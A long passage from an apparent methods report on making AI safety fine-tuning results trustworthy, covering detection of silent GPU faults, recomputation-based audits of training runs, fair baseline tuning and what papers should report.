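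Faults elsewhere in the forward pass tend to make numbers unusually large or small. After each attention and feed-forward block, the model adds the block's output to its running representation of the text. In four selected layers, TrainSDC measures how much this changes the representation's size and compares each GPU with the median of the others. It raises an alarm when one GPU's deviation exceeds 2.5 times the largest seen in 100 fault-free steps or in the last 64 steps, whichever is larger. That GPU must also stand out clearly from the next most unusual one. A factor of 1 caused false alarms in 8.5% of clean steps for one model and 16.5% for the other. The lowest value tested that caused no false alarms in either model was 2.5.

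For the backward pass, TrainSDC reduces the harm from bit flips instead of detecting them. It multiplies the loss, and therefore every gradient, by 2¹⁵, then divides the gradients by 2¹⁵ before updating the weights. This changes which exponent bits are 0 and which are 1. For example, a gradient of 2⁻¹⁷ in bfloat16 has a 0 in the exponent bit worth 16, so flipping that bit multiplies the gradient by 65,536. After scaling, the gradient is 2⁻² and the same bit is 1, so flipping it divides the gradient by 65,536, which does much less damage to the update.

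Xia and colleagues tested TrainSDC on six GPUs by training models with the architectures of Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B from random weights. They injected a fault in almost every step. TrainSDC slowed training by 1.65% for the Llama model and 6.76% for the Qwen model. Its forward checks detected 71% of the forward faults in the Llama model and 63% in the Qwen model, with one false alarm in 1,628 clean steps. The checks detected all faults in the queries and keys, but fewer than half of the forward faults that affected only ten values.

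When each fault affected 100,000 values, the unprotected runs broke down, while the runs protected by TrainSDC finished with a loss only about 0.0006 higher than in training without faults. With ten values per fault, gradient scaling alone reduced the Llama model's increase in loss from 0.017 to 0.0003. Most of TrainSDC's protection against small faults therefore came from gradient scaling, which doesn't detect faults.

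Xia and colleagues also ran Altenbernd and colleagues' detector and measured a slowdown of 11% to 12%, far above the original estimate of about 1%. With ten corrupted values per fault, the Llama model's loss still rose by 0.011. The two groups used different models, hardware and software, so the figures don't show how much the detector would slow other setups.

TrainSDC assumes that faults are temporary and won't affect two calculations in the same way. All the incidents at ByteDance came from lasting defects, but these caused errors irregularly, so computing the queries and keys twice might still reveal some of the errors. TrainSDC's tests used only injected faults.

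### Finding the faulty machine

AEGIS can identify the GPU that made an error, which an alarm based on the loss can't do. When other tests don't find the faulty machine, ByteRobust repeats the job on smaller groups of machines.

1. ByteRobust divides the machines into six groups of four consecutive numbers and runs a smaller version of the job on each. The group with machines 12 to 15 fails.
2. It then regroups them by the remainder after dividing their numbers by 6. The group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails.

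Only machine 13 is in both failing groups. The method narrows the fault to one machine as long as no group has more machines than there are groups. It also assumes that only one machine is faulty, which Wan and colleagues say is typical of silent corruption.

The method works only if the fault appears in both rounds. A fault that shows up in only half of the repeats has a 25% chance of being caught in both. The method also takes many machines away from training while it runs. Wan and colleagues needed it for only 1.23% of the failures in 19 large jobs. Simpler steps, such as removing a machine after a clear hardware alarm or restarting the job, resolved most of the others.

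Ma and colleagues suggest checking continuously with a shadow replica, an extra copy of the model. At each step, the shadow replica selects one of the regular copies, processes the same examples and compares the gradients. Google similarly used standby machines to scan for corruption when it trained its Gemini models.

With *N* regular copies, one shadow adds 1/*N* to the hardware and checks each copy once every *N* steps on average. For eight copies, it adds 12.5% more hardware and has a one-in-eight chance of catching an error that occurs in a single step. For 1,000 copies, it adds only 0.1%, but the chance falls to one in 1,000. It would still catch frequent errors eventually. Ma and colleagues didn't test the idea, and it works only if healthy machines compute identical gradients for the same examples.

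### Returning to a clean checkpoint

Even after the faulty machine is found, the model's weights may still contain its errors. Training has to go back to a checkpoint from before the first error, so it matters how quickly the error is detected. AEGIS usually confirms a fault soon after it happens. A jump in the loss may come much later, and a checkpoint saved just before the jump could already be corrupted. If nobody knows when the errors began, the safest choice is to restart from the last checkpoint whose weights match those from repeating the computation on another machine.

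Frequent checkpoints reduce lost work. Wan and colleagues note that many systems save one every 30 minutes or every 100 steps. ByteRobust saves one after every step with a slowdown of less than 0.9%, because it keeps copies in other machines' memory instead of sending them to remote storage. A small group can get a similar benefit by keeping several older checkpoints instead of overwriting a single file.

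ByteRobust also keeps spare machines ready, so it can remove any suspicious machine at once and investigate it later. It estimates how many machines will fail in a day and keeps enough spares for 99% of days. For example, if each of 1,000 machines has a 0.1% chance of failing on a given day, four spares are enough.

A suspect GPU should stay out of use until someone has found the cause. Restarting it may make the symptoms disappear for weeks, so passing a test right after a restart is not enough evidence that the GPU works correctly.

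### Why one clean rerun proves little

Repeating a suspicious run on the same GPU may not reveal a fault. One of Lei and colleagues' faulty GPUs went wrong in only one of 50 identical runs. If this GPU corrupts 1 run in 50, the chance that *n* runs all look clean is 0.98^*n*, or 98% for a single run. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a GPU had this fault should lower the estimate only to 49.5% after one clean run.

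To have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, 0.98^*n* must fall to 0.05. This gives

*n* = ln 0.05/ln 0.98 ≈ 148,

so it takes about 150 runs. Even this number is uncertain, because it rests on a single bad run. One failure in 50 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.05% to 11%, for which the required number of runs would range from almost 6,000 to 27.

Rerunning the training on another GPU of the same type and comparing the final weights bit for bit is better than testing whether the original GPU works correctly in general. The rerun should use the same software, seed and deterministic settings. It tests whether the result depended on the original GPU, which matters more for a safety comparison. If the original run was corrupted, a second GPU that works correctly will produce different weights.

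Rerunning the training on the original GPU would expose a rare error, because the error probably wouldn't happen again and the two sets of weights would differ. But if the GPU makes the same mistake every time, both runs will produce the same wrong weights. A rerun on a different GPU would probably expose this kind of error, since the second GPU is unlikely to have the same defect. If the two GPUs produce different weights, running the training on a third can usually show which result is wrong.

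If researchers repeat the computation on a different model of GPU, differences in rounding alone will change the weights. They can then compare only the scores, which requires runs with several seeds.

### A procedure for a small laboratory

A small laboratory can check for corruption without changing any kernels. It needs at least two nodes (servers) with the same type of GPU and the same software. All the checks use deterministic mode and a hash, which is a short value computed from a file. If any bit of the file changes, the hash almost certainly changes too. The laboratory should compute the hash on the CPU so that the hashing doesn't depend on the GPU under test.

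1. **Do a reference run on every node.** Each node starts from the same weights and trains for perhaps 100 steps on the same examples. The gradients and final weights should have the same hash on every node. ByteRobust's version uses a single step, but a longer run gives irregular faults more chances to appear. It is best to use the actual model and training data, since some faults depend on the input. The nodes should repeat this run after the experiment, in case one became faulty along the way.

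2. **Repeat some training steps on another node.** At regular intervals, the software saves the weights, the optimizer's state, the state of the random generator and the next batch. Another node loads these files, repeats the step and compares the hash of the updated weights. Saving a separate hash for each layer helps to locate any difference.

3. **Swap the nodes between the method and the baseline.** In the running example, the new method could train on node A and the baseline on node B, and then both could train again with the nodes exchanged and the same seeds. Each method's final weights should have the same hash on both nodes.

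Repeating one step in every 100 adds about 1% to the computation, plus the time to save the files, but catches only about 1% of isolated errors. If a node made an error in one step out of 100, 50 checks over a run of 5,000 steps would have only about a 40% chance of detecting any of these errors. Repeating every step between two checkpoints is more thorough because an error anywhere in that stretch will nearly always change the final weights.

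The swap repeats both runs in full, which doubles the training compute and adds 384 GPU-hours for the two one-day fine-tunes in the example. If each method's hashes match across the two nodes, corruption on either node is very unlikely to explain the 22-answer gap. If only one method's hashes differ, a third run of that method on another node can show which result to discard.

A laboratory that already plans to train with several seeds may prefer to use its computing time for those runs rather than for identical ones. It can train the new method on node A for odd-numbered seeds and on node B for even-numbered ones, with the baseline on the opposite node each time. This requires no extra runs and keeps a faulty node from affecting only one method. But without identical runs to compare, the laboratory would notice a faulty node only if it changed the scores by more than changing the seed does.

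## Checking another group's training run by recomputing parts of it

When researchers release a model's weights with a paper, readers usually have to trust that the weights came from the data, code and settings the paper describes. The researchers could have trained for fewer steps than they reported, used another learning rate or added examples they didn't mention, by mistake or on purpose. Repeating the whole run would test this but would take as much compute as the original, while recomputing a few parts takes less. Engineers also recompute parts of a run to find faulty chips, but here the checker can't assume that the trainer kept honest records.

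### Storing and sealing the records

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) sets out the basic scheme. The trainer saves a checkpoint every *k* steps and records the settings, the examples in each batch and a signature of the data. The checker loads one checkpoint, trains for *k* steps on the recorded batches and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

To recompute part of a training run, a checker needs checkpoints that hold more than the model's weights. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a system for checking fine-tuning that a client has bought from an outside company. Each of its checkpoints also holds AdamW's running averages, the state of the random number generator, and the positions in the learning-rate schedule and the data. These checkpoints are small with LoRA. An adapter with 20 million weights, plus AdamW's two averages for each weight,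 takes about 240 MB in 32-bit numbers. If all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model were fine-tuned, each checkpoint would take about 84 GB.

The trainer must also commit to its records before learning which segments the checker will choose. Otherwise it could run only those segments properly and invent the rest. In ReplayAudit, the trainer hashes every record and links the hashes in a chain, so changing any record changes the final hash. The checker draws segments at random only after receiving the final hash. This hash lets the checker detect later edits, but the records could have been false from the start, so the checker still has to recompute some of them.

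### How many segments to check

Suppose a run has 1,000 segments, 10 of them are false, and the checker recomputes 50 chosen at random. The chance of missing all 10 is

(990/1000) × (989/999) × … × (941/951) ≈ 0.60,

so the chance of finding at least one is about 40%. To raise it to 95%, the checker would need about 258 segments, roughly a quarter of the run. If 100 segments were false, 50 checks would find at least one more than 99% of the time. If only one were false, they would find it 5% of the time.

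Sampling is therefore likely to catch a trainer who skipped much of the work, but it will probably miss one who changed a single batch, for example to plant a backdoor. In the running example, checking 5% of the 192 GPU-hour run would take about 10 GPU-hours.

The checker can also focus on steps that look unusual. ReplayAudit ranks the steps by their reported changes in loss and weights, takes part of the sample from the top of the ranking, and draws the rest from the remaining steps. In 200-step runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, the top group contained 9 of 15 steps with an altered learning rate but only 1 of 15 skipped updates.

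Xia, Xu and Wang then compared audits of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each sampling enough steps to have a 90% chance of selecting a false one. The ranking cut the audit time by 49% and 67% in two settings with altered learning rates, but increased it by 38% in one with skipped updates. To set the sample sizes, they used the positions of the false steps, which a real checker wouldn't know. Plain random sampling is safer for someone who doesn't know what kind of false step to expect.

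### Finding the first step where two runs differ

Suppose a second group repeats the whole run, gets different final weights, and each group blames the other. Both have a hash for each of the 1,000 segments. They first compare the hashes after segment 500. If these match, the runs diverged later; otherwise, they had already diverged by then. The groups then compare hashes at the middle of the half where the divergence began, and repeat. Each comparison halves the number of remaining segments, and since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, about 10 comparisons are enough to find the segment where the runs first diverged.

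Both groups agree on the weights at the start of that segment but not at the end, so at least one of them computed it wrongly. A third party can settle the dispute by recomputing that segment alone.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) uses this search between a trainer and an auditor. The search saves work only for the judge, because the auditor still has to repeat the entire run.

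*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) adapts an older idea, refereed delegation. A client gives the same job to two or more companies and can identify the correct result if at least one of them is honest. If all of them cheat, the client may accept a wrong result.

Hashes are so short that each company can send up to 100 at once, so Verde compares many checkpoints per round instead of halving. The companies rerun the stretch of training where their hashes first differ, saving checkpoints more often, and repeat this until they reach a single step. With 20 checkpoints per round, they rerun 1/20 + 1/400 + … of the training, or about 5%. Verde then searches within that step for the first operation, such as one matrix multiplication, where the two companies' records differ. The referee has to recompute at most that one operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed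 to run the model.

### Why different GPUs break the comparison

Comparing hashes works only if two honest runs give identical bits, and on different GPUs they usually don't. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) found some of the reasons by giving NVIDIA's tensor cores carefully chosen numbers to multiply and add. When an A100 adds 16 products to a running total, it adds the first eight and then the other eight. An H100 adds all 16 at once and keeps one more binary digit. Both chips cut off the digits that don't fit instead of rounding to the nearest value.

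The sum 65,504 + 0.001 − 65,504 + 0.001 should equal 0.002. By the paper's description, an A100 can't keep anything smaller than about 0.00195 next to a number as large as 65,504, so it drops both small terms and returns 0. An H100 can keep steps half that size, so it returns about 0.00195. The paper reports 0 for an L40S and 0.0020 for an A100, but it also finds that these two chips add in the same way, so the 0.0020 may be from an H100.

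### Accepting small differences

Jia and colleagues allow for these differences by having the checker accept a segment if the distance between the recomputed and recorded weights is below a threshold. To save work, the checker recomputes only the largest updates in each pass through the data, on the theory that false records tend to contain unusually large updates. Jia and colleagues argued that forging a record would take at least as much work as training the model.

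Later work refuted that claim. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed the first attacks, but Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that these worked only in some settings or not at all. They then developed attacks that needed less computation and worked more generally, and tested them on image classifiers. A fixed tolerance wide enough to allow for rounding differences in honest training could also let through steps that never took place. Checking the largest updates made the problem worse, because a dishonest trainer could influence which updates the checker chose.

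A tolerance that depends on the size of each update stopped all the attacks known at the time. But Fang and colleagues couldn't prove that it would stop others, and they conclude that a proof requires a better theory of how training behaves.

Tolerances also weaken claims about the data. The distance between two checkpoints reduces millions of weights to one number, so different checkpoints can fall below the same threshold, as *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes how a trainer can replace some examples in a record with others that produce almost the same updates. A record that passes the check may therefore not show which examples the trainer used.

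*TAO* (2025) sets a separate tolerance for each type of operation, using both theoretical error limits and measured differences. If two parties' results differ by more than the tolerance, a search narrows the dispute to one operation. Separate tolerances leave less room for cheating than a single threshold for all the weights, and the trainer can keep using fast standard kernels.

### Making honest runs agree exactly

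The alternative is to remove the rounding differences. Srivastava and colleagues train in 64-bit arithmetic and round the output of each layer to 32 bits. This removes most differences between GPUs, but results can still differ when a value lies near the halfway point between two 32-bit numbers. If the GPUs rounded to whole numbers, for example, one might compute 2.4999 and round to 2, while another computed 2.5001 and rounded to 3. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded values near a halfway point, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

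They fine-tuned GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, and trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million. The final weights matched exactly across three types of NVIDIA GPU (A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti). The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per step. But the trainer can't predict which ones, so it stores far more, about 20 MB per step for GPT-2 after compression, or about 100 GB for a 5,000-step run.

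A dishonest trainer could record the wrong rounding direction for some of these values, and the auditor would copy it. The trainer could then choose among several slightly different models, but all of them would come from the declared data and settings. In the researchers' tests, rounding differences between GPUs changed the model much less than a different data order did.

Arun and colleagues object that nothing guarantees the differences will stay within the extra digits. Their library, RepOps, instead fixes the order of additions. A GPU can still compute many entries of a matrix product at once, but it adds the terms within each entry one after another. This method needs no rounding record but is often much slower. The table gives the extra training time that the two studies measured.

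| Method | Model | GPU | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded rounding | GPT-2 and ResNet-50 | A40, Titan XP, RTX 2080 Ti | 20% to 40% |
| Fixed order | DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | T4 | 258% |
| Fixed order | DistilBERT | A100 | 312% |
| Fixed order | Llama, 1 billion | T4 | 374% |
| Fixed order | Llama, 1 billion | A100 | 67% |
| Fixed order | Llama, 8 billion, with LoRA | A100 | 126% |

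With recorded rounding, the auditor's run took 30% to 70% longer than ordinary training. In 2025, RepOps worked only in 32-bit precision and on one GPU at a time. ReproFuse later applied the same principle to inference.

Donaghy and colleagues extended RepOps to a cluster and used it to pretrain OPEN-1B, a model with 1.61 billion parameters. They fixed the order in which the GPUs combined their gradients. They also computed each random number from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so every type of chip got the same value. The training data formed one numbered sequence, and the number of GPUs affected only which GPU processed which part.

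The release includes a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Anyone can recompute a step on an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple chip or an ordinary processor and compare the bits. Many volunteers could together check every step by recomputing a few each, though none could repeat the whole run alone. Checking every step would expose even a single altered batch, which a small random sample would probably miss.

Hawkeye lets the trainer keep its usual GPU and has the checker imitate that GPU's arithmetic on a CPU. The CPU results matched those from real GPUs on all 100,000 random 16 by 16 matrix products. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices took 41 to 53 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro. At that speed, a training step for a 1-billion-parameter model on 4,096 tokens would take roughly two and a half hours, because it needs about as much multiplication as 180 such products. Badash and colleagues tested the method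 on their own GPU kernels and haven't yet built it into a complete model.

The simplest option is to use the same type of GPU and software as the trainer, with deterministic kernels. Xia, Xu and Wang repeated 2,100 LoRA training steps this way, on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and every bit matched. In a separate test, a random audit of a 7-billion-parameter run caught a false report of an update's size. Checks aimed at steps known to be false also caught false losses and skipped updates.

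Cryptographic proofs could remove the need to recompute anything. The trainer would produce a short mathematical proof that it had followed the agreed procedure, and could keep its data private. But Arun and colleagues estimate that producing such a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program. One proof system needed 22 minutes for a single training step of a small image classifier, while Srivastava and colleagues needed 6 seconds to train and audit a similar step.

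### What a successful check establishes

If every segment matches bit for bit, the released weights came from the stated starting weights, data, code and settings. If only a random sample matches, the trainer probably didn't falsify a large part of the run. Neither result shows that the trainer's code does what the paper says. For instance, the original simulated attack on RepNoise left the data unshuffled, and an exact replay would have done the same and matched.

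The check also can't show that the declared data were harmless. Xia, Xu and Wang explicitly say that ReplayAudit can't detect harmful examples that the trainer openly included. Someone still has to read the data, which may be difficult if they contain private or dangerous material.

For a safety comparison, the larger problem is that an honest record of one run doesn't show the runs that the researchers left out. Suppose the new method in the running example is no safer than the baseline, and both average 0.75. If the researchers train the new method with ten seeds and publish only the best result, its expected score is about 0.69, given the standard deviation of 0.039 assumed earlier. The baseline, trained once, has an expected score of 0.75. Both models would pass a bit-for-bit check, yet the difference in expected scores comes entirely from choosing the best seed. Registering the seeds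 and the number of runs with the checker before training would make this selection harder.

Even if the researchers ran each method once and honestly, the check can't show that they tuned the baseline fairly or that the result would hold for another model. It also doesn't cover the harmfulness scores, so the checker still has to test the released models.

No published safety training result appears to have been checked this way. The demonstrations used image classifiers, general fine-tuning and one pretraining run. ReplayAudit comes closest to a typical safety fine-tune in model size and method, and its approach needs no special kernels. A group that wants others to check its work should save full checkpoints, the batch order and the software versions during training, because it can't recover missing records later without repeating the run.

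## Running and reporting the baseline

If the original researchers treated the baseline worse than their own method, for example by tuning it less, even an exact reproduction repeats the unfair comparison.

### How a baseline ends up at a disadvantage

Some papers copy the baseline's score from an earlier paper, although scores from different evaluation packages may not be comparable. Running the baseline again doesn't help if the prompt template is wrong. Alderete and colleagues made this mistake in pilot runs of their reference model, a prompted 8-billion-parameter model, when they gave it two start-of-text markers instead of one. After they removed the extra marker, its score differed from the pilot score by more than the 0.5 points they had allowed.

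The baseline may also be an old checkpoint that its developers have since improved. It may have had only one training run, which happened to go badly, while the new method had several.

Unequal tuning can create a gap in scores between equally good methods. Suppose each method's harmfulness score varies between reasonable settings with a standard deviation of 0.03. On average, the lower of two scores is 0.56 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 20 is 1.87 below. The best score from 20 trials would therefore be about 0.039 lower on average than the best from two, a difference of about 17 answers out of 440.

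Part of that gain may be real, because some settings are better than others, but the baseline would have gained from better settings too. If the researchers choose the settings using the test requests, the rest of the gain is luck. Alderete and colleagues first compared five learning rates on their test set, and the better ones raised accuracy by 1.04 to 1.34 points. They calculated that picking the best of five on the test set could produce a gain of 1.03 points by chance, so they switched to choosing the rate on separate validation data.

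### A two-point lead that disappeared after tuning

Their study also has the clearest measurement of how tuning affects a safety-related comparison, although they trained prompt classifiers, not models that refuse requests. They compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights. At first, they used a learning rate recommended in earlier work for each method. Over 15 seeds, full fine-tuning averaged 84.63% accuracy and LoRA 82.57%. The 90% confidence interval for the 2.06-point difference was 1.17 to 2.95, so chance differences between training runs were unlikely to explain it.

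Alderete and colleagues then tuned both methods the same way, trying six learning rates from one eighth to five times the original, with five seeds for each. Both methods did best at a quarter of their original rate. Compared with that rate, the original lowered full fine-tuning's score by only 0.2 points but LoRA's by 3.4. With the new rates and 15 seeds each, LoRA scored 84.45% and full fine-tuning 84.07%. The interval for the difference lay well inside the 2-point margin they had set in advance for calling the methods equivalent.

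The first comparison used a recommended learning rate for each method and tuned neither. This put LoRA at a disadvantage because it was much more sensitive to the learning rate. Running more seeds would only have measured the misleading gap more precisely. A better learning rate also reduced LoRA's standard deviation between seeds from 1.99 points to 0.65, so a badly tuned baseline can look unstable as well as weak.

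The full search covered only one of the study's two models. On the other, full fine-tuning beat LoRA by about 2.7 points when the models learned only the labels. Halving LoRA's learning rate in one of those tests raised its accuracy by 1.67 points, so tuning might close much of that gap too.

### Understated baselines in reasoning research

The best-known audits concern mathematical reasoning, not safety. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for language models. Most of the papers reported a score for the model before training that was far below its score in official releases or standardized evaluations. In several cases, the trained model did worse than the properly evaluated original model.

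Unsuitable prompts, sampling temperatures and length limits may have lowered the baseline scores, and so may software that failed to find the answer in the model's output. If so, training may have mainly taught the model to follow the answer format, which a better prompt can achieve without training.

One of the seven papers, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that even random rewards greatly improved a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH500. The paper put the model's accuracy before training at about 49%, while a standardized evaluation found 64.3%. The table shows how much the claimed gains, in percentage points, would shrink if the baseline were 64.3% and the scores after training stayed the same.

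| What the training rewarded | Claimed gain | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer format | 16.4 | 1.1 |
| Random answers | 21.4 | 6.1 |
| Correct answers to a single problem | 24.4 | 9.1 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.6 | 9.3 |
| The model's most common answer | 26.5 | 11.2 |
| Correct answers | 28.8 | 13.5 |

The correction also reduces the gain from random rewards relative to the gain from correct rewards, from about three quarters in the original figures to less than half with the higher baseline.

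This calculation assumes that a better evaluation would raise only the baseline. A reader commenting on a forum version of the analysis, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, pointed out that a better evaluation might add about 15 points to every score, which would leave the gains unchanged. Chandak and his co-authors agreed that someone should evaluate all the models the same way, but as far as they knew, no checkpoints had been released for the papers' models. The reader reasonably concluded that the papers provided too little evidence for their claims, not that the claims were false. Releasing the trained models could have settled the question.

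In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on models with public weights. They used the same evaluation package and type of GPU for every model, tuned the sampling settings for each, and ran the smaller tests with ten seeds. The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on three math tests. On one of these, AIME'24, the three Open-RS models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% in the new runs, while the model they started from scored 28.7% with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. None of the improvements was statistically significant.

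Other gains held up. DeepScaleR, which had the same starting point as Open-RS, reached 37.0%. On MATH500, two reinforcement learning methods raised the Qwen model's score from 64.3% to 76.9% and 79.4%, although Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scored 82.9%. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) links the conflicting conclusions in this field to how well a model already suits the task, so understated baselines may not be the only cause.

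### Audits of preference and safety training

No one seems to have done a similar audit of safety fine-tuning, rerunning a set of published methods against properly tuned baselines. The closest study is *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026). It compares picking pairs of answers at random for preference training with active selection, which picks the pairs expected to teach the model most. Both methods used the same starting model, prompts and number of labelled pairs. One of the three settings trained models to be harmless.

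Active selection did not consistently outperform random selection in how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's. Each cycle of active selection also took about 20 times as long, so comparing the methods at equal numbers of labels gave active selection far more computing time. With equal time, random selection could have used many more labels.

Active selection did help one small model, Gemma-2B. In the harmlessness setting with one judge, random selection lowered the model's general accuracy by an average of 9.6 points, while active selection left it almost unchanged. The standard deviation for random selection was 15.9 points because some runs collapsed, so a comparison with one seed per method could easily have missed the difference.

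The experiments also show why a safety comparison needs a capability test. When a weak judge guided the training, some models won more than 90% of the comparisons while their accuracy on standard tests fell by over 10 points. The experiments did not measure how many harmful requests the models fulfilled.

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) criticizes earlier studies of fine-tuning and safety as under-specified or limited in the settings they tested. Comparisons of safety classifiers have a related problem. Alderete and colleagues note that developers of LoRA-trained classifiers have compared them with fully fine-tuned ones that also differed in base model and training data. Such a comparison can show which classifier is better, but it can't isolate the effect of the training method.

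### Giving both methods equal treatment

A fair comparison needs decisions before the final runs begin:

1. **Reproduce the baseline's published result first.** Use its original code, then move it to the stack that the new method uses. If the score gets worse, the new implementation may be wrong. *SafeTune* (2026), a library of safety methods, can help, because its developers check each implementation against the original description and document known deviations.
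2. **Use the same starting checkpoint and data budget.** The budget should be stated both in training examples and in GPU-hours, since methods can be equal in one and far apart in the other. If the new method needs extra safety examples, the baseline should also have a run with them.
3. **Allow the same number of tuning trials.** The ranges should suit each method, because the best learning rate for LoRA can be ten times that for full fine-tuning. If the best value lies at the edge of a range, the range should be wider.
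4. **Choose the settings on separate requests.** The lowest harmfulness score can't be the only criterion, since a model that refuses everything would win. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* instead bases the choice on tasks with answers that can be checked. One way to do this is to pick the safest setting that loses no more than 1 point of accuracy.
5. **Apply one stopping rule.** Both methods could stop after the same number of examples, or both could use the checkpoint that does best on the validation requests. Letting only the new method pick its best checkpoint gives it extra trials.
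6. **Use the same seeds, machines and evaluation configuration.** Each model should still get the chat template that its developers specify, even if the two templates differ.

Alderete and colleagues wrote their analysis plans before the runs and recorded a hash of each file so that later changes would be visible. They list 26 corrections to those plans. They also found a mistake in the training settings that had left most of a newly added output layer at its random starting values. It affected only one group of LoRA runs, which they reran. An error like this in the baseline would make the new method look better, and the researchers would have little reason to look for it.

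### What existing standards require

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, requires a checklist with every paper. Authors answer each question "yes", "no" or "not applicable" with a short justification, and a "no" isn't by itself a reason for rejection. They must say whether the paper explains how to reproduce its main results, gives the training settings and how they were chosen, reports error bars, and states the computing resources used. Under the guidelines, they should also report the compute used in preliminary or failed experiments. The checklist has no separate question about whether the baseline was tuned as much as the new method.

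The disclosure card that Li and colleagues propose, called GRID, covers the evaluation in more detail. It has six fields:

- the exact configuration, with a hash of the model's weights
- the score in that configuration
- the lowest, average and highest scores over a named set of configurations
- how often a pass or fail verdict changes between configurations
- how stable the ranking of models is
- what the evaluators didn't vary

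For the fourth field, suppose a model passes a safety threshold in a share *p* of *n* configurations. The share of pairs of configurations with opposite verdicts is then 2*n*/(*n* − 1) × *p*(1 − *p*). If the model passes in 9 of 12, this is 24/11 × 0.75 × 0.25, or 41%, which a single reported "pass" would not show.

The card has no fields for how the models were trained, so readers can't use it to detect a poorly tuned baseline. Li and colleagues also warn that a developer can manipulate it by choosing which configurations to include. They want an independent authority to control the card when it is used officially.

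For every training run, Alderete and colleagues' software saves the GPU model, driver, library versions, code commit and a fingerprint of the installed software. It also records which layers the adapter covers, the number of trained weights and the prediction for each test item. It reads the hardware details from the machine instead of copying them from the settings file, where they could be wrong. All 437 records have the same code commit and software fingerprint.

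These records have gaps. The researchers kept no weights, so when they later found an error in one of their robustness tests, they couldn't repeat the test without retraining and left the result out. The fields they list also omit a hash of the training data, which their software downloads from the public source. They found that 219 of the 1,964 test prompts in that source also appear in its training data and reported this to the maintainers. If the maintainers correct the files, someone who downloads them later could train on different data without noticing.

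### How often papers meet these standards

No one seems to have counted how many safety training papers follow any of these standards. The 4% figure cited earlier for sharing individual results dates from 2018 and isn't specific to safety.

In more recent work on reasoning, Hochlehnert and colleagues listed the evaluation settings for 21 models. The number of answers per problem ranged from 1 to 64, and the length limit from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens. The list gives no evaluation package for four models and no sampling settings for another. A completed checklist wouldn't make such scores comparable, but it would make the differences in settings easier to see.

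### What to report

The table orders the fields by the largest change each factor caused in the studies covered so far. The figures come from different tests, and some measure accuracy instead of harmfulness, so the order is only a rough guide to what matters in a particular comparison.

| What to report for both methods | Why: the largest change found |
|---|---|
| Evaluation package, prompt template, scoring rule, decoding and precision | 51 points after Li and colleagues repaired their evaluation code |
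| Every training seed and its score | 37 points between seeds for RepNoise |
| Judge, its instructions and any human checks | 25 points between two judges on some attacks |
| Settings tried and how the final ones were chosen | 19 points between learning rates for LoRA |
| Training framework, version and code commit | 11 points between two frameworks in reinforcement learning on math |
| Training data, stopping rule and choice of checkpoint | 7 points between 4,000 and 29,095 training examples |
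| Discarded runs, restarts and loss spikes | 6 points, by calculation, from publishing only the best of ten equally good runs |
| Hardware checks and which machine ran each job | 4 points on faulty servers, apart from two runs that failed completely |
| GPU, serving software and batch size for the answers | 2.4% of refusal labels |
| Starting checkpoint, with a hash of its weights | Not measured, but different starting models make the methods impossible to compare |

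Researchers need a reason to discard a run, and they need to apply the same rule to both methods. If they restart runs of their own method that have a loss spike but keep baseline runs that have one, they remove bad luck from only their own method's results. It is safer to keep every run that finishes and to restart a failed run with the same seed.

### The running example, reported badly and well

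The first version below is typical of a short methods section. The second describes a larger, equally imaginary experiment on the same question.

| Field | Reported badly | Reported well |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | "440 requests, default settings" | Named package and commit; each model's official template; no system message; greedy decoding; bfloat16; all prompts and answers stored |
| Seeds and scores | 0.75 and 0.70 | 11 seeds per method, every score listed; means 0.73 and 0.70, standard deviation 0.039 for both |
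| Judge | "An LLM judge" | Model version and full instructions; a second judge; blind human labels for 100 answers per method |
| Tuning | "We tuned our method" | Six learning rates with three seeds each for both methods, chosen on 200 other requests with at most 1 point of accuracy lost |
| Training software | "PyTorch" | Same framework, version and commit for both; list of installed packages; loss mask described |
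| Data and stopping | "Trained to convergence" | Same 10,000 examples, with a hash of the file; one epoch; last checkpoint |
| Discarded runs | Nothing | One baseline run crashed and restarted with the same seed; one run of the new method had a loss spike and stayed in the results |
| Hardware checks | Nothing | Matching reference runs on both nodes before and after; both methods used the same node for each seed |
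| Serving | "One GPU" | H100, named software version, batches of 32; a repeat on one model changed 2 of 440 labels |
| Starting model | "An 8B chat model" | Repository version and a hash for each weights file |

In the second version, tuning lowers the baseline's score from 0.75 to 0.73, which narrows the gap from 0.05 to 0.03. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −0.005 to 0.065, so the new method may be safer, but the experiment doesn't establish that. The result is less impressive, but a reader can tell how far to trust it and what another group would have to repeat.

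### Cost, secrecy and unsafe models

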